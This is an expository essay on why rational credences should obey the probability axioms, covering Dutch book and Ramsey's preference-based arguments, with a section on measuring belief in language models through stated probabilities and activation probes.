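# Why rational degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms, and what this means for measuring belief in language models

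## Degrees of belief and the probability axioms

Probabilism is the claim that a rational agent's degrees of belief satisfy the axioms of probability. It is a central thesis of Bayesian epistemology, which studies how strongly one should believe things and how evidence should change the strength of those beliefs. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti gave the classic arguments for probabilism in the 1920s and 1930s. Later arguments start from axioms on preference, rules for plausible reasoning, or the aim of being close to the truth. More recently, some researchers have used the probability axioms to test whether a number obtained from a language model represents a belief.

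### Credences and propositions

The everyday categories of belief, disbelief and suspended judgment leave out how confident a person is. Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* gives the example of a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brake several times a day but would not bet it on fusion. If she reads about a new difficulty in reactor design, she may still believe that fusion is viable, but less firmly.

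All-or-nothing beliefs that each seem reasonable can also be jointly inconsistent. In the lottery paradox, which Titelbaum takes from Kyburg, a fair lottery with exactly one winner has sold a million tickets. It seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also to believe that some ticket will win, but these beliefs cannot all be true. With degrees of belief, one can consistently be 99.9999% confident that any given ticket will lose and fully confident that one will win, since a million chances of one in a million add up to 1.

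A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It describes the agent rather than the world. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Mary, who thinks a coin is fair when it actually lands heads 30% of the time. Her credence in heads is 0.5, regardless of the coin's bias.

Credences are about propositions. A convenient way to model a proposition is as the set of possible cases in which it is true. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that, on this model, the sentences "it is 10°C in Edinburgh" and "it is 50°F in ..." express the same proposition, because they are true in exactly the same cases. We can then define logical terms using sets. "Not A" contains the cases outside A, "A and B" contains the cases in both, and "A or B" contains the cases in at least one. A entails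 B if every case in A is also in B. Two propositions are incompatible if they share no case.

Probability theory works with collections of propositions called algebras. If A and B belong to an algebra, so does any proposition built from them with "not", "and" and "or". For example, the question whether it will rain tomorrow has two cases, and its algebra contains four propositions: "rain", "no rain", "rain or no rain" (true in both cases) and "rain and no rain" (true in neither).

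### The axioms

A probability function P assigns a number to every proposition in an algebra and satisfies three axioms, which the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in their standard form in 1933:

- **Non-negativity.** P(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
- **Certainty for logical truths.** P(A) = 1 if A is true in every possible case.
- **Finite additivity.** P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B are incompatible.

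Kolmogorov also adopted a stronger form of additivity that covers infinite sequences of propositions. De Finetti rejected it, and the finite form is enough for nearly everything that follows.

Some of what the axioms require is a matter of convention. For example, measuring belief from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 would make nobody less rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes both non-negativity and certainty for logical truths as largely conventional. The textbook chapter *Probabilism* treats only the 0-to-1 range that way and counts certainty for logical truths as a substantive demand. These views can be reconciled, because the choice of 1 as the maximum is conventional, but requiring maximum belief in every logical truth is substantive, since a person could easily doubt a complicated one. Additivity is substantive on either account,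 so any argument for probabilism has to justify it.

Conditional probability needs one more formula. The probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that falls on cases where A is also true:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0.

Some authors treat this ratio formula as the definition of conditional credence, the confidence one has in A on the supposition that B. Others regard conditional credence as a distinct state of mind and the formula as a further constraint on rational belief.

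### What follows from them

Several consequences come up again and again in tests of people and machines, and the proofs are short.

A and "not A" cannot both be true, so P(A or not A) = P(A) + P(not A) by additivity. "A or not A" is true in every case, so its probability is 1. Therefore P(not A) = 1 − P(A), which is called the *complement rule*.

The conjunction bound is the rule that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. The cases where A is true divide into those where B is also true and those where B is false, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). Since P(A and not B) cannot be negative, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). By the same reasoning, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). More generally, if A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

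The *law of total probability* follows from dividing A into the same two parts and rewriting the probability of each part with the ratio formula: P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

Numbers from an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* show how these rules fit together. Let the probability of snow be 0.3, of wind 0.6, and of both together 0.2. The conjunction bound holds because 0.2 is no greater than either of the other two probabilities. Then P(snow | wind) = 0.2 / 0.6 = ⅓. Snow without wind has probability 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and no wind has probability 0.4, so P(snow | no wind) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The law of total probability recovers the probability of snow: ⅓ × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3.

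In the other direction, P(wind | snow) = 0.2 / 0.3, or two thirds. The two conditional probabilities differ. Applying the ratio formula twice gives Bayes' theorem, which relates them: P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

These rules all relate credences held at a single time. The usual rule for changing credences in response to evidence is conditionalization, under which an agent who learns only B should adopt its old P(A | B) as its new credence in A. The three axioms do not entail this rule.

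### An agent who breaks them

Now take an agent with credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.5 that it will not.

Each number is acceptable alone, but together they violate the axioms. Rain and no rain are incompatible, so by additivity the agent's credence in "rain or no rain" should be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. But "rain or no rain" is a logical truth, so its probability is 1. If the agent is certain that it will either rain or not, as nearly anyone would be, it violates additivity. To satisfy additivity, it would have to give the logical truth a credence of 1.1, which would violate the certainty axiom.

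An agent that has never considered "rain or no rain", and has no credence in it, has not strictly violated any axiom, but no credence it could add would satisfy all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* distinguishes two versions of probabilism that treat such gaps differently. On the standard version, a rational agent has a credence in every proposition of the algebra, and those credences form a probability function. On the weaker version, which de Finetti defended, an agent may have gaps as long as someone could fill them in to get a probability function without changing the existing credences. The weaker version is the useful one for measurement because experimenters only ever elicit a handful of credences. A set of credences is therefore *coherent* if it agrees with at least one probability function, and incoherent otherwise.

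Every probability function on the four propositions about rain gives some number p to rain, 1 − p to no rain, 1 to "rain or no rain" and 0 to "rain and no rain". The agent could therefore make its credences coherent by changing those for rain and no rain to 0.6 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, 0.55 and 0.45, or even 0.02 and 0.98. The axioms do not favor any of these over the others.

Calling these credences incoherent assumes that "no rain" covers exactly the cases that "rain" leaves out. If the agent counts a light drizzle as both, the two propositions overlap, and credences of 0.6 and 0.5 may be coherent. Anyone who elicits credences through sentences faces this problem.

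### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Coherent credences can be very inaccurate. Suppose an agent has credence 0.01 in rain and 0.99 in no rain every morning for ten days, and it rains on nine of them. The agent's credences sum to 1 each morning and break none of the axioms, but on nine of the ten days they are far from what happened.

The Brier score measures how wrong an agent's credences are. It is the squared distance between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), summed over propositions, so lower is better. On a rainy day the coherent agent scores 0.99² + 0.99², or about 1.96, close to the worst possible score of 2. The incoherent agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41. *Accuracy* is closeness to the truth in this sense, so the incoherent agent is far more accurate here. An argument that connects coherence with accuracy therefore needs a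 subtler claim than that coherent agents are always more accurate than incoherent ones.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on interpretations of probability, coherence plays roughly the same role for credences as consistency does for all-or-nothing beliefs. Beliefs can be consistent and all be false, and credences can likewise be coherent but inaccurate.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives probability 0.7, 70% turn out true. The second agent fails here too, since an event to which it gave 0.01 happened 90% of the time. A better-calibrated forecaster can still be less accurate. The Alignment Forum's *Calibration* page compares one person who is 60% confident in a series of two-way choices and right 60% of the time with another who is 99% confident and right 90% of the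 time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, but the second knows more. If we score each person's confidence in the chosen answer by its squared distance from the truth, where lower is better, the first averages 0.24 and the second about 0.10.

Calibration is tied to coherence because frequencies obey the axioms. Over any run of days, the proportions with and without rain sum to 1, so an agent that gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain on each of those days cannot match both frequencies. But a coherent agent need not be calibrated, as the agent with 0.01 shows. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian forecaster expects to be well calibrated in the long run. That expectation is based on the forecaster's own probabilities, so if those are bad, the expectation is too. Dawid thought the theorem had destructive implications for the theory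 of coherence.

### A norm, not a description

Probabilism is a claim about what rationality demands. It does not imply that people meet the demand, and often they don't. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s, people who had to estimate a quantity drifted toward a random number that the experimenters had just shown them. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, such findings cast doubt on Bayesian theory as a description of human thought. They leave open whether it is right about how people should think. (Many psychologists do now use Bayesian models descriptively, for instance of vision, but that is an empirical project with its own evidence.)

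Human failures do raise an objection to the norm, though. If "ought" implies "can", a norm that nobody can follow looks suspect. Probabilism requires credences to be precise real numbers that fit together exactly, and it requires certainty in every logical truth, including those too complicated for the agent to recognize. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology is that an ideal can be worth striving for even if no one reaches it. This reply is reasonable, but it works only if one incoherent agent can be closer to the ideal than another, and if being closer benefits the agent.

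### Language models and probes

The same distinction applies to language models. We can ask whether a model's credences are coherent, and separately whether they ought to be. Before asking either, we need to decide where in the model to look for a credence.

A large language model is a program that predicts text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the common type works. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a simple neural network transforms each token's vector separately. These intermediate vectors are among the model's internal activations. The model uses the last token's vector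 at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a passage, the program selects a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

Developers first train the model to predict existing text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Then they train it on human ratings of its answers, or on a substitute for those ratings.

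At every step, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and these token probabilities sum to 1. But they are probabilities of the next piece of text, not of rain. A user can also ask how likely rain is, and the model may write "60%". The model produces this stated probability the same way it produces any other text. If the user asks in a new conversation how likely a dry day is, the model may write "50%". Nothing in the mechanism forces the two answers to sum to 1.

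Researchers can also train a probe, a small separate model that estimates some quantity, such as confidence in a sentence, from the network's activations. The probe might receive the vector for the sentence's last token at some middle layer, but it never receives the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to using a brain scan to infer whether a person considering a claim believes it.

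A probe always outputs something, so we need a standard for when its output counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, one of which is coherence. If what the probe finds comes in degrees, they want those degrees to obey the probability axioms, at least approximately. They cite arguments by Ramsey, de Finetti, Cox, Savage, Joyce and others that rational credences are coherent, but don't go through them. Several of these arguments concern an agent that bets or has preferences, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that a language model has any preferences.

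## The betting argument: de Finetti's theorem and the Dutch book

The best-known argument for probabilism is about betting. De Finetti published it in 1937, though Ramsey had already remarked in a 1926 essay that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone who broke the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose the agent money however things turn out. (The origin of the name is uncertain, but Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, finds it in print by 1955, in a paper by Lehman that credits it to bookmakers.) The argument rests on the theorem that an agent's prices allow a Dutch book exactly when they violate the probability axioms. Hardly anyone disputes this theorem, but philosophers disagree about how prices relate to beliefs and why exposure to a sure loss would make a belief irrational.

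### Credences as prices

De Finetti wanted a definition of degree of belief that could be used to measure it. In his setup, a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. The agent names a price for the ticket, and an opponent then decides whether the agent buys or sells at that price. Since the agent may have to buy if its price is too high or sell if it is too low, it should name the price at which it doesn't mind which side it takes. That price, in dollars, is its credence in rain.

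More generally, an agent with credence q in A pays qS for a bet with stake S, which returns S if A is true and nothing if A is false. The agent's net gain is S − qS if A is true and −qS if A is false. If S is negative, the agent is selling the bet.

De Finetti meant this as a definition of credence, not just a way to measure it. Without such a definition, he wrote, the notion would have stayed "at the level of verbal diarrhoea". The philosopher David Christensen quotes the remark in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) and replies that few people still think we should define a quantity by one procedure for measuring it. The argument can also start from a weaker premise, that a credence of q in A makes q the right price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true.

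### Making the book

The agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 50 cents for a ticket on no rain. If a bookie sells it both, it pays $1.10 in total. Exactly one of the tickets will pay $1, so the agent loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. If each ticket paid $1,000 and the prices rose in proportion, it would lose $100.

The bookie doesn't need to know anything about the weather. Hájek adds that the bookie need not be clever either, since a bumbling one could sell the same two tickets by accident. A bookie who knew tomorrow's weather could also win money from a coherent agent, but only in the weather that actually occurs, not in every possible case. If the agent's prices were too low, say 40 and 50 cents, the bookie would buy both tickets for 90 cents and collect $1.

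The same method works against any failure of additivity. Suppose A and B are incompatible, and the agent's prices are a for A, b for B and r for "A or B". If a + b is greater than r, the agent buys tickets on A and on B and sells a ticket on "A or B". The agent loses a + b − r on these trades, and the later payouts never recover it. If A or B turns out true, the agent collects $1 on one ticket and pays $1 on another. If neither does, no ticket pays. If a + b is less than r, the bookie reverses every bet.

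For each of the other two axioms, a single bet is enough to guarantee a loss for an agent who violates it. An agent whose price for a logical truth is below $1 will sell a ticket on it for that price and then have to pay out $1. If its price is above $1, it will buy the ticket and get only $1 back. An agent with a negative price for a ticket will pay someone to take it, and may then have to pay out on it as well.

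For conditional credences, de Finetti used a bet that the parties call off if its condition fails. A bet on A given B pays $1 if A and B are both true and nothing if B is true and A is false. If B is false, the buyer gets the price back. The agent's conditional credence in A given B is its price for this bet. In the earlier weather example, wind had probability 0.6 and snow together with wind had probability 0.2, so the ratio formula gives ⅓ for snow given wind. Suppose an agent has those two credences but prices the called-off bet at 0.50. The bookie then arranges three bets:

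- The agent buys the called-off bet on snow given wind for $0.50.
- The agent sells a $1 ticket on "snow and wind" for $0.20.
- The agent buys a ticket that pays $0.50 if there is wind. At its credence of 0.6, this costs $0.30.

| Outcome | Called-off bet | Ticket sold on "snow and wind" | Ticket on wind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and snow | +0.50 | −0.80 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Wind, no snow | −0.50 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
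| No wind | 0 | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

The stake on wind equals the agent's price for the called-off bet, so the agent's loss in every row is the conditional price times the price of wind, minus the price of "snow and wind", which here is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.1. The loss is zero only if the conditional price satisfies the ratio formula. If the conditional price is too low, the bookie reverses all three bets. The agent makes all these bets at one time. David Lewis later argued for conditionalization by constructing books from bets placed before and after the agent learns something.

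### The theorem in both directions

Suppose an agent has posted prices for bets on a finite list of propositions. Some finite set of bets at those prices makes the agent lose money in every possible case if and only if no finitely additive probability function agrees with all the prices. The list can leave propositions out, so this matches the definition of coherence given earlier.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* sets out a geometrical proof based on de Finetti's own. Write the agent's prices as a point c = (c₁, …, cₙ). Each possible case is also a point, w, with a 1 for every proposition on the list that is true in that case and a 0 for every one that is false. The rain agent's prices are the point (0.6, 0.5), and the two cases are (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for no rain. If S = (S₁, …, Sₙ) lists the stakes, the agent's net gain in case w is

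S · (w − c) = S₁(w₁ − c₁) + … + Sₙ(wₙ − cₙ).

The *convex hull* of the cases is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In the rain example it is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose points (p, 1 − p) are exactly the coherent pairs of prices. A probability function gives each case a weight, and the probability of a proposition is the total weight of the cases in which it is true. That total is also the proposition's coordinate in the weighted average of the cases. So for a list of any length, the prices are coherent if and only if c lies in the hull.

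Suppose c lies outside it. Let c* be the nearest point of the hull to c, and draw the plane through c* at right angles to the line from c* to c. This plane separates c from the hull. If any part of the hull lay on c's side, moving from c* a little way toward it would bring us closer to c, and c* would not be the nearest point. Now let the stakes be S = c − c*. The agent's gain in any case w splits into two terms:

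S · (w − c) = S · (w − c*) − S · (c − c*).

The first term is zero or negative, because w is on the plane or on its far side. The second term subtracts the squared distance from c* to c, which is positive, so the agent loses in every case. For the rain agent, c* is (0.55, 0.45), so both stakes are 0.05 and the loss is half a cent. Multiplying the stakes by 20 gives the original $1 tickets and the loss of 10 cents.

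For the other direction, suppose c lies in the hull, so it is a weighted average of the cases. With the same weights, the agent's gains average to S · (c − c) = 0. Numbers with an average of zero cannot all be negative, so no choice of stakes produces a loss in every case.

A coherent agent can still make bets that never gain and sometimes lose. If its credence in rain is 0, it will give away a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, so it loses a dollar if it rains and breaks even otherwise. Hájek calls this a semi-Dutch book. Shimony used such books in 1955 to argue that a rational agent is never certain of anything that could be false. An agent that conditionalizes on a piece of evidence breaks this rule, because its credence in that evidence becomes 1.

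Kemeny and Lehman independently published proofs of the second direction, the converse theorem, in 1955. Presentations of the argument often leave it out, which Hájek calls "a gaping loophole". If coherent agents could also be made to lose for certain, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to be coherent. Hájek compares this to arguing that people should follow a rule because everyone who breaks it eventually dies, when everyone who follows it dies too.

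Both directions also depend on which cases count as possible. Hájek notes that a person may reasonably doubt that water is H₂O, even though there may be no possible world in which a bet against it would pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Richard Pettigrew suggests counting a loss as sure only if it occurs in every world that is possible for all the agent knows. The doubter then avoids a sure loss, because those worlds include one in which water is something else.

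### Infinitely many bets

The theorem covers finitely many bets and supports finite additivity. Kolmogorov's stronger axiom, countable additivity, requires the credence that at least one of an infinite sequence of incompatible propositions is true to equal the sum of the credences in each.

De Finetti rejected countable additivity because of an infinite lottery. Suppose a lottery has a ticket for every whole number, exactly one ticket wins, and the agent has no reason to favor any of them. If the agent gives every ticket the same credence of winning, that credence must be 0, because any positive number added to itself enough times exceeds 1. But the agent is certain that some ticket will win, so their credence in that is 1. Finite additivity allows this combination, while countable additivity forbids it because infinitely many zeros sum to 0.

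A bookie who could make infinitely many bets would exploit such an agent. The agent would sell a $1 bet on every ticket for $0, and when one ticket wins, the agent loses $1. Colin Howson notes in *Beyond Finite Additivity* (2024) that if only a finite sum may change hands, an agent avoids a book of this kind if and only if their degrees of belief satisfy countable additivity and the other axioms.

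This is weaker support than finite additivity gets, because nobody can place and settle infinitely many bets. Also, an infinite set of choices can be bad even though each choice is good and the chooser is perfectly rational. Hájek retells an example by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants above all to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as many pieces as she can. She will be expelled if she takes infinitely many pieces, but not if she takes finitely many. Taking one more piece never changes which of these she has done, so she is always better off taking it. But if she takes every piece, she is expelled, which is worse for her than taking none.

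Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, found de Finetti's reasons for rejecting countable additivity compelling and the coherence argument for the axiom mistaken. His posthumous 2024 paper is less favorable to de Finetti. Lester Dubins had shown that giving up countable additivity has a strongly paradoxical consequence. Howson defends a much weaker rule that blocks the paradox but also prohibits the infinite lottery. He leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity. The choice affects much of probability theory because, as Howson observed in the abstract of a talk, the theorems on which a quantity converges "with probability 1" depend on the axiom.

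### From sure loss to irrationality

The theorem is about prices, so it supports a conclusion about rationality only if we judge credences by the choices they lead to. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) compares this to recognizing false prophets by their behavior and corrupt trees by their fruit.

However, an incoherent agent can refuse every bet, and most people rightly believe that no bookie is waiting to exploit them. Hájek remarks that anyone who goes to Venice might die a painful death there, but that possibility is hardly a reason to stay away. Jackson and Pargetter answered this objection in 1976 by starting from situations in which the agent must post prices and an opponent chooses the stakes and the sides. If the opponent wants to make money, posting prices of 0.6 and 0.5 is foolish.

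Credences that would be foolish to bet on may still be reasonable to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an agent that knows logic alone settles whether some sentence is true, but cannot tell whether it is true or false. A credence of ½ reflects the agent's evidence. As a posted price, though, ½ is sure to be exploitable, while a guess of 0 or 1 might be exactly right. If the agent must bet, it may do better to post a price that differs from its credence.

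The prices people accept for bets can also differ from their credences. A person who needs a dollar for the bus may gamble at terrible odds to get it. In a case Hájek adapts from Howson, you may have a low credence that you will ever know the CIA is spying on you, given that it is, because the CIA is good at hiding. Yet you would pay a lot for a bet that you will know, called off if the CIA isn't spying on you. You would find out that the bet was on only by learning that the CIA was spying, and then you would have won. De Finetti later preferred a different criterion of coherence, based on a quadratic penalty, because strategic considerations can distort the prices people quote.

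Hájek also gives a parallel argument, which he calls the Czech Book argument. Reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain. If the rain agent *sells* both its tickets, it takes in $1.10 and pays out $1. So only incoherent agents are open to sure gains when trading at exactly their own prices. By the same reasoning as in the Dutch book argument, one ought to be incoherent.

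Hájek fixes this by assuming that an agent accepts any bet that is fair *or better than fair* at its own prices. A coherent agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain would then buy the rain ticket for 55 cents and the no-rain ticket for 35, and make a sure 10 cents. Coherent and incoherent agents can therefore both make sure gains, but only incoherent agents can suffer sure losses, because a coherent agent's average gain, weighted by its own probabilities, is zero or more, which would be impossible if it lost in every case. This answers the mirror argument, but it gives an incoherent agent no reason to change if it expects to meet only generous bookies.

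A deeper difficulty is that prices that are fair individually may not be fair together. The rain agent would presumably refuse to pay $1.10 for both tickets if a bookie offered them as a pair, since the pair is obviously worth $1. The argument therefore needs the *package principle*, that an agent values a set of bets at the sum of the values it gives to each bet.

The principle has counterexamples. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, a man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might take either of two $2 bets for a chance to win enough to buy a newspaper, but not both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. One bet can also affect the outcome of another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour would make him less likely to win a bet on her mood.

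One reply is to keep the stakes small. A few cents won't leave an agent short of bus fare, so the need for bus fare cannot explain why the agent would pay 11 cents for a pair of tickets that returns 10. (But as Ramsey had noticed, people may not bother with trifles.) Another reply is to settle the bets in utility instead of money, where utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. But the usual way to define utility is through a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility under some probability function. As Hájek says, anyone who has such a theorem already has an argument for probabilism and may not need the Dutch book.

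Small stakes solve the problem of the bus fare but not that of the wife's mood. Probabilists also hold that every violation of the axioms is irrational, even one that involves only propositions on which bets interfere with each other. The principle also comes close to assuming the conclusion. If A and B are incompatible, a ticket on A and a ticket on B together pay exactly what a ticket on "A or B" pays. So assuming that the price of the pair is the sum of the two prices amounts to assuming additivity for prices.

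Even if the argument survives these objections, it might show only that incoherence is imprudent. Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures people who violate probability theory. People would then have an excellent reason to be coherent, but that reason would have nothing to do with how good their beliefs were as beliefs.

### The book as a symptom

Many defenders agree that the loss of money isn't what matters. Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt, both following Ramsey, hold that the sure loss only illustrates an inconsistency that the agent has whether or not it bets. Armendt calls it "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving two different evaluations to the same thing. The rain agent values a guaranteed dollar at $1, but values it at $1.10 when it comes as two tickets. On this view, it doesn't matter that bookies are rare or that the agent might end up on the winning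 side.

But some incoherent agents don't have divided minds. Someone who is 90% confident that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and hasn't heard that it has been proved, has a single opinion about a single proposition. A critic of the package principle will also deny that two separate tickets and one certain dollar are the same thing to the agent.

Christensen has a different objection, which is that the argument looks for the fault in a person's preferences. If someone is more confident in P than in "P or Q", the fault could lie in their preferences only if credences consisted at least partly of preferences. Christensen argues that they don't. If a belief's connections to other states of mind make it the belief it is, then its connections to other beliefs should count as much as its connections to preferences. But connections between beliefs can fail, since a person can strongly believe P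 without believing "P or Q" strongly enough, and probabilism would not be worth stating if they couldn't. There is then no reason to think that the connections to preferences cannot fail too.

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, adds that confidence explains much besides choices, such as fear of an intruder, an athlete's poor performance and the placebo effect. We can also imagine a person who gradually loses all preferences. That person would not stop believing things as a result.

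In place of the definition, Christensen proposes that a credence *sanctions* certain odds as fair. For example, a credence of ⅔ in a proposition sanctions a bet on it at 2 to 1. Other things being equal, a person with that credence ought to regard the bet as fair, but they need not put up $200 against $100, since they may be risk-averse or short of money. Christensen then argues that if someone can work out, without knowing anything about the world, how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, something is wrong with the odds, and also with any single set of beliefs that sanctions them all. Christensen offers this as intuitive support for probabilism and says it is not a knock-down proof.

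The link between credences and fair odds may assume part of what the betting argument is meant to prove. A bet is usually called fair if its expected value is zero. For the rain ticket at 60 cents, the standard calculation is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0. But the rain agent's credence in no rain is 0.5, not 0.4, so its own credences give 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60 = −0.06, and the bet looks bad to it. As Brian Hedden pointed out in 2013, the standard calculation uses the complement rule, which is a large part of probabilism. Christensen had anticipated a worry of this kind and replied that a person who knew nothing of the laws of probability could still see that ⅔ confidence goes with odds of 2 to 1. That is plausible, but odds of 2 to 1 already divide confidence between a proposition and its negation, so a critic can reasonably ask whether the intuition is independent of the complement rule.

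Howson and Peter Urbach tried to bring the argument closer to ordinary logic. They identify an agent's credence with the odds it considers fair, whether or not it is willing to bet. Incoherent odds cannot all be fair, because together they guarantee one side a profit. An incoherent agent therefore makes a set of claims that cannot all be true, just like someone with inconsistent beliefs. Christensen objects that an agent could have a credence without making any claim about odds. The agent with credence ½ in a sentence that it knows to be either logically true or logically false is again a counterexample, because it knows that ½ is not the fair price.

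Patrick Maher criticized both versions in 1997. Howson and Urbach had explained fairness through a basic notion of advantage to avoid mentioning preference or utility, but Maher argued that this fails. If fairness does depend on what the agent values, the man with the bus fare is a problem for them too.

Christensen's first version has the same problem with packages, because beliefs that sanction each of two bets need not sanction the pair. The 2004 revision begins with "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. If a simple agent is incoherent, its beliefs sanction a set of bets that is certain to lose money, so those beliefs are defective. Christensen concludes that the same beliefs would be defective in anyone.

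Maher also attacked this version in 2006. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry identifies the last step as the weak point, because the simple agent's problem comes from its beliefs and its desire for money together. This objection seems right. If the rain agent values every dollar equally and prices each ticket by its credence, it is committed to paying $1.10 for tickets that return $1 in total. If it values nothing, credences of 0.6 and 0.5 still look like a mistake, but the betting argument can't show why.

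## Ramsey's argument: measuring belief through preference

De Finetti identified credences with the prices an agent would accept for bets. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, had already judged betting a "fundamentally sound" way to measure belief, but an inexact one. It is inexact because each extra dollar matters less than the last, people may like or hate gambling, and the offer of a bet may change what someone thinks. Ramsey wanted to infer what an agent values and believes from its preferences alone, and then prove that beliefs measured this way obey the laws of probability.

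### Belief as a basis of action

Ramsey rejected the idea of measuring a belief by the intensity of the feeling of conviction that comes with it. He thought it obvious that the two are different, because nobody feels strongly about things they take for granted. He also doubted that measuring feelings would give the right numbers. The natural unit would be the smallest difference a person can notice, and he saw no reason why the step from ⅓ to ½ should contain as many noticeable differences as the equal step from ⅔ to ⅚. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, thinks Ramsey dismissed this unit too quickly, since the mathematician Norbert Wiener had published a sophisticated theory of measuring sensations by such thresholds in 1921.

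Ramsey also argued that, even if we can measure feelings, probability is concerned with belief as a basis of action. He took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. Bertrand Russell had objected that many beliefs never lead to action. Ramsey compared such beliefs to arsenic, which is poisonous even if it never kills anyone, because it would kill anyone who ate it. He added that physicists had measured electric currents by how far they deflected a needle, while only guessing at what a current was. Suppes answers that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wanted to know more about currents than their effects, and that we should want the same for beliefs.

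Ramsey's example is a traveler at a crossroads who takes the road that seems more likely to be right, then sees someone across the fields who could give directions. The more confident the traveler is, the less far they will walk to ask. To turn the distance into a credence, let arriving at the right place be worth 10 and arriving at the wrong place 0, and let every 100 yards of walking cost 1. Suppose the traveler would walk 400 yards to ask, but no farther. Now imagine ten such journeys, with the chosen road right on six of them. Never asking brings a total of 60. Asking every time brings 100 and costs 40, which also leaves 60. So a traveler for whom 400 yards is the limit has a credence of 0.6 in being on the right road. In general,

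credence = 1 − f(d) / (r − w),

where d is the farthest the traveler would walk, f(d) is the cost of walking that far, and r and w are the values of arriving at the right and the wrong place.

### A scale of values

This calculation assumes we already know how much the traveler values each outcome. Otherwise, we can't tell whether someone who refuses to walk 500 yards is confident or just tired. Ramsey solved this by finding one proposition for which we can identify the agent's credence before knowing how much the agent values anything.

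Take an agent that prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo, and offer it two options:

- Rome if a coin lands heads, Oslo if it lands tails
- Oslo if the coin lands heads, Rome if it lands tails

If the agent is indifferent between getting Rome on heads and getting Rome on tails, its credence in heads is ½. With a higher credence it would rather have Rome on heads, and with a lower one it would rather have Rome on tails. It doesn't matter how much it prefers Rome to the other prize.

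The test fails if the agent cares about the condition itself. Suppose the condition is rain and the prizes are a picnic and a trip to the cinema. An agent that thinks rain is as likely as not will still prefer the option that offers the picnic if the day is dry and the cinema if it rains. Ramsey therefore used an *ethically neutral* proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference to how much the agent values anything else. ("Ethically" is misleading, since the agent's values need not be moral.) His first axiom is that there is an ethically neutral proposition in which the agent has credence ½.

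If heads is such a proposition, we can use the agent's choices to tell when two differences in value are equal. Let a, b, c and d be the values of four outcomes. If the agent is indifferent between "a if heads, d if tails" and "b if heads, c if tails", then a + d = b + c, because each outcome has a weight of ½. So a − b = c − d.

In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley (2004) reconstructs how this leads to a scale. We give one outcome the value 0 and a better one 100. An outcome exactly as good to the agent as a toss-up between those two gets 50, one as good as a toss-up between 50 and 100 gets 75, and so on. An outcome gets 200 if a toss-up between it and 0 is as good as 100 for certain. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but ratios of differences do not depend on them. Ramsey listed eight axioms that preferences must satisfy for this to work. He did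 not fully prove that they suffice, and he thought doing so would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

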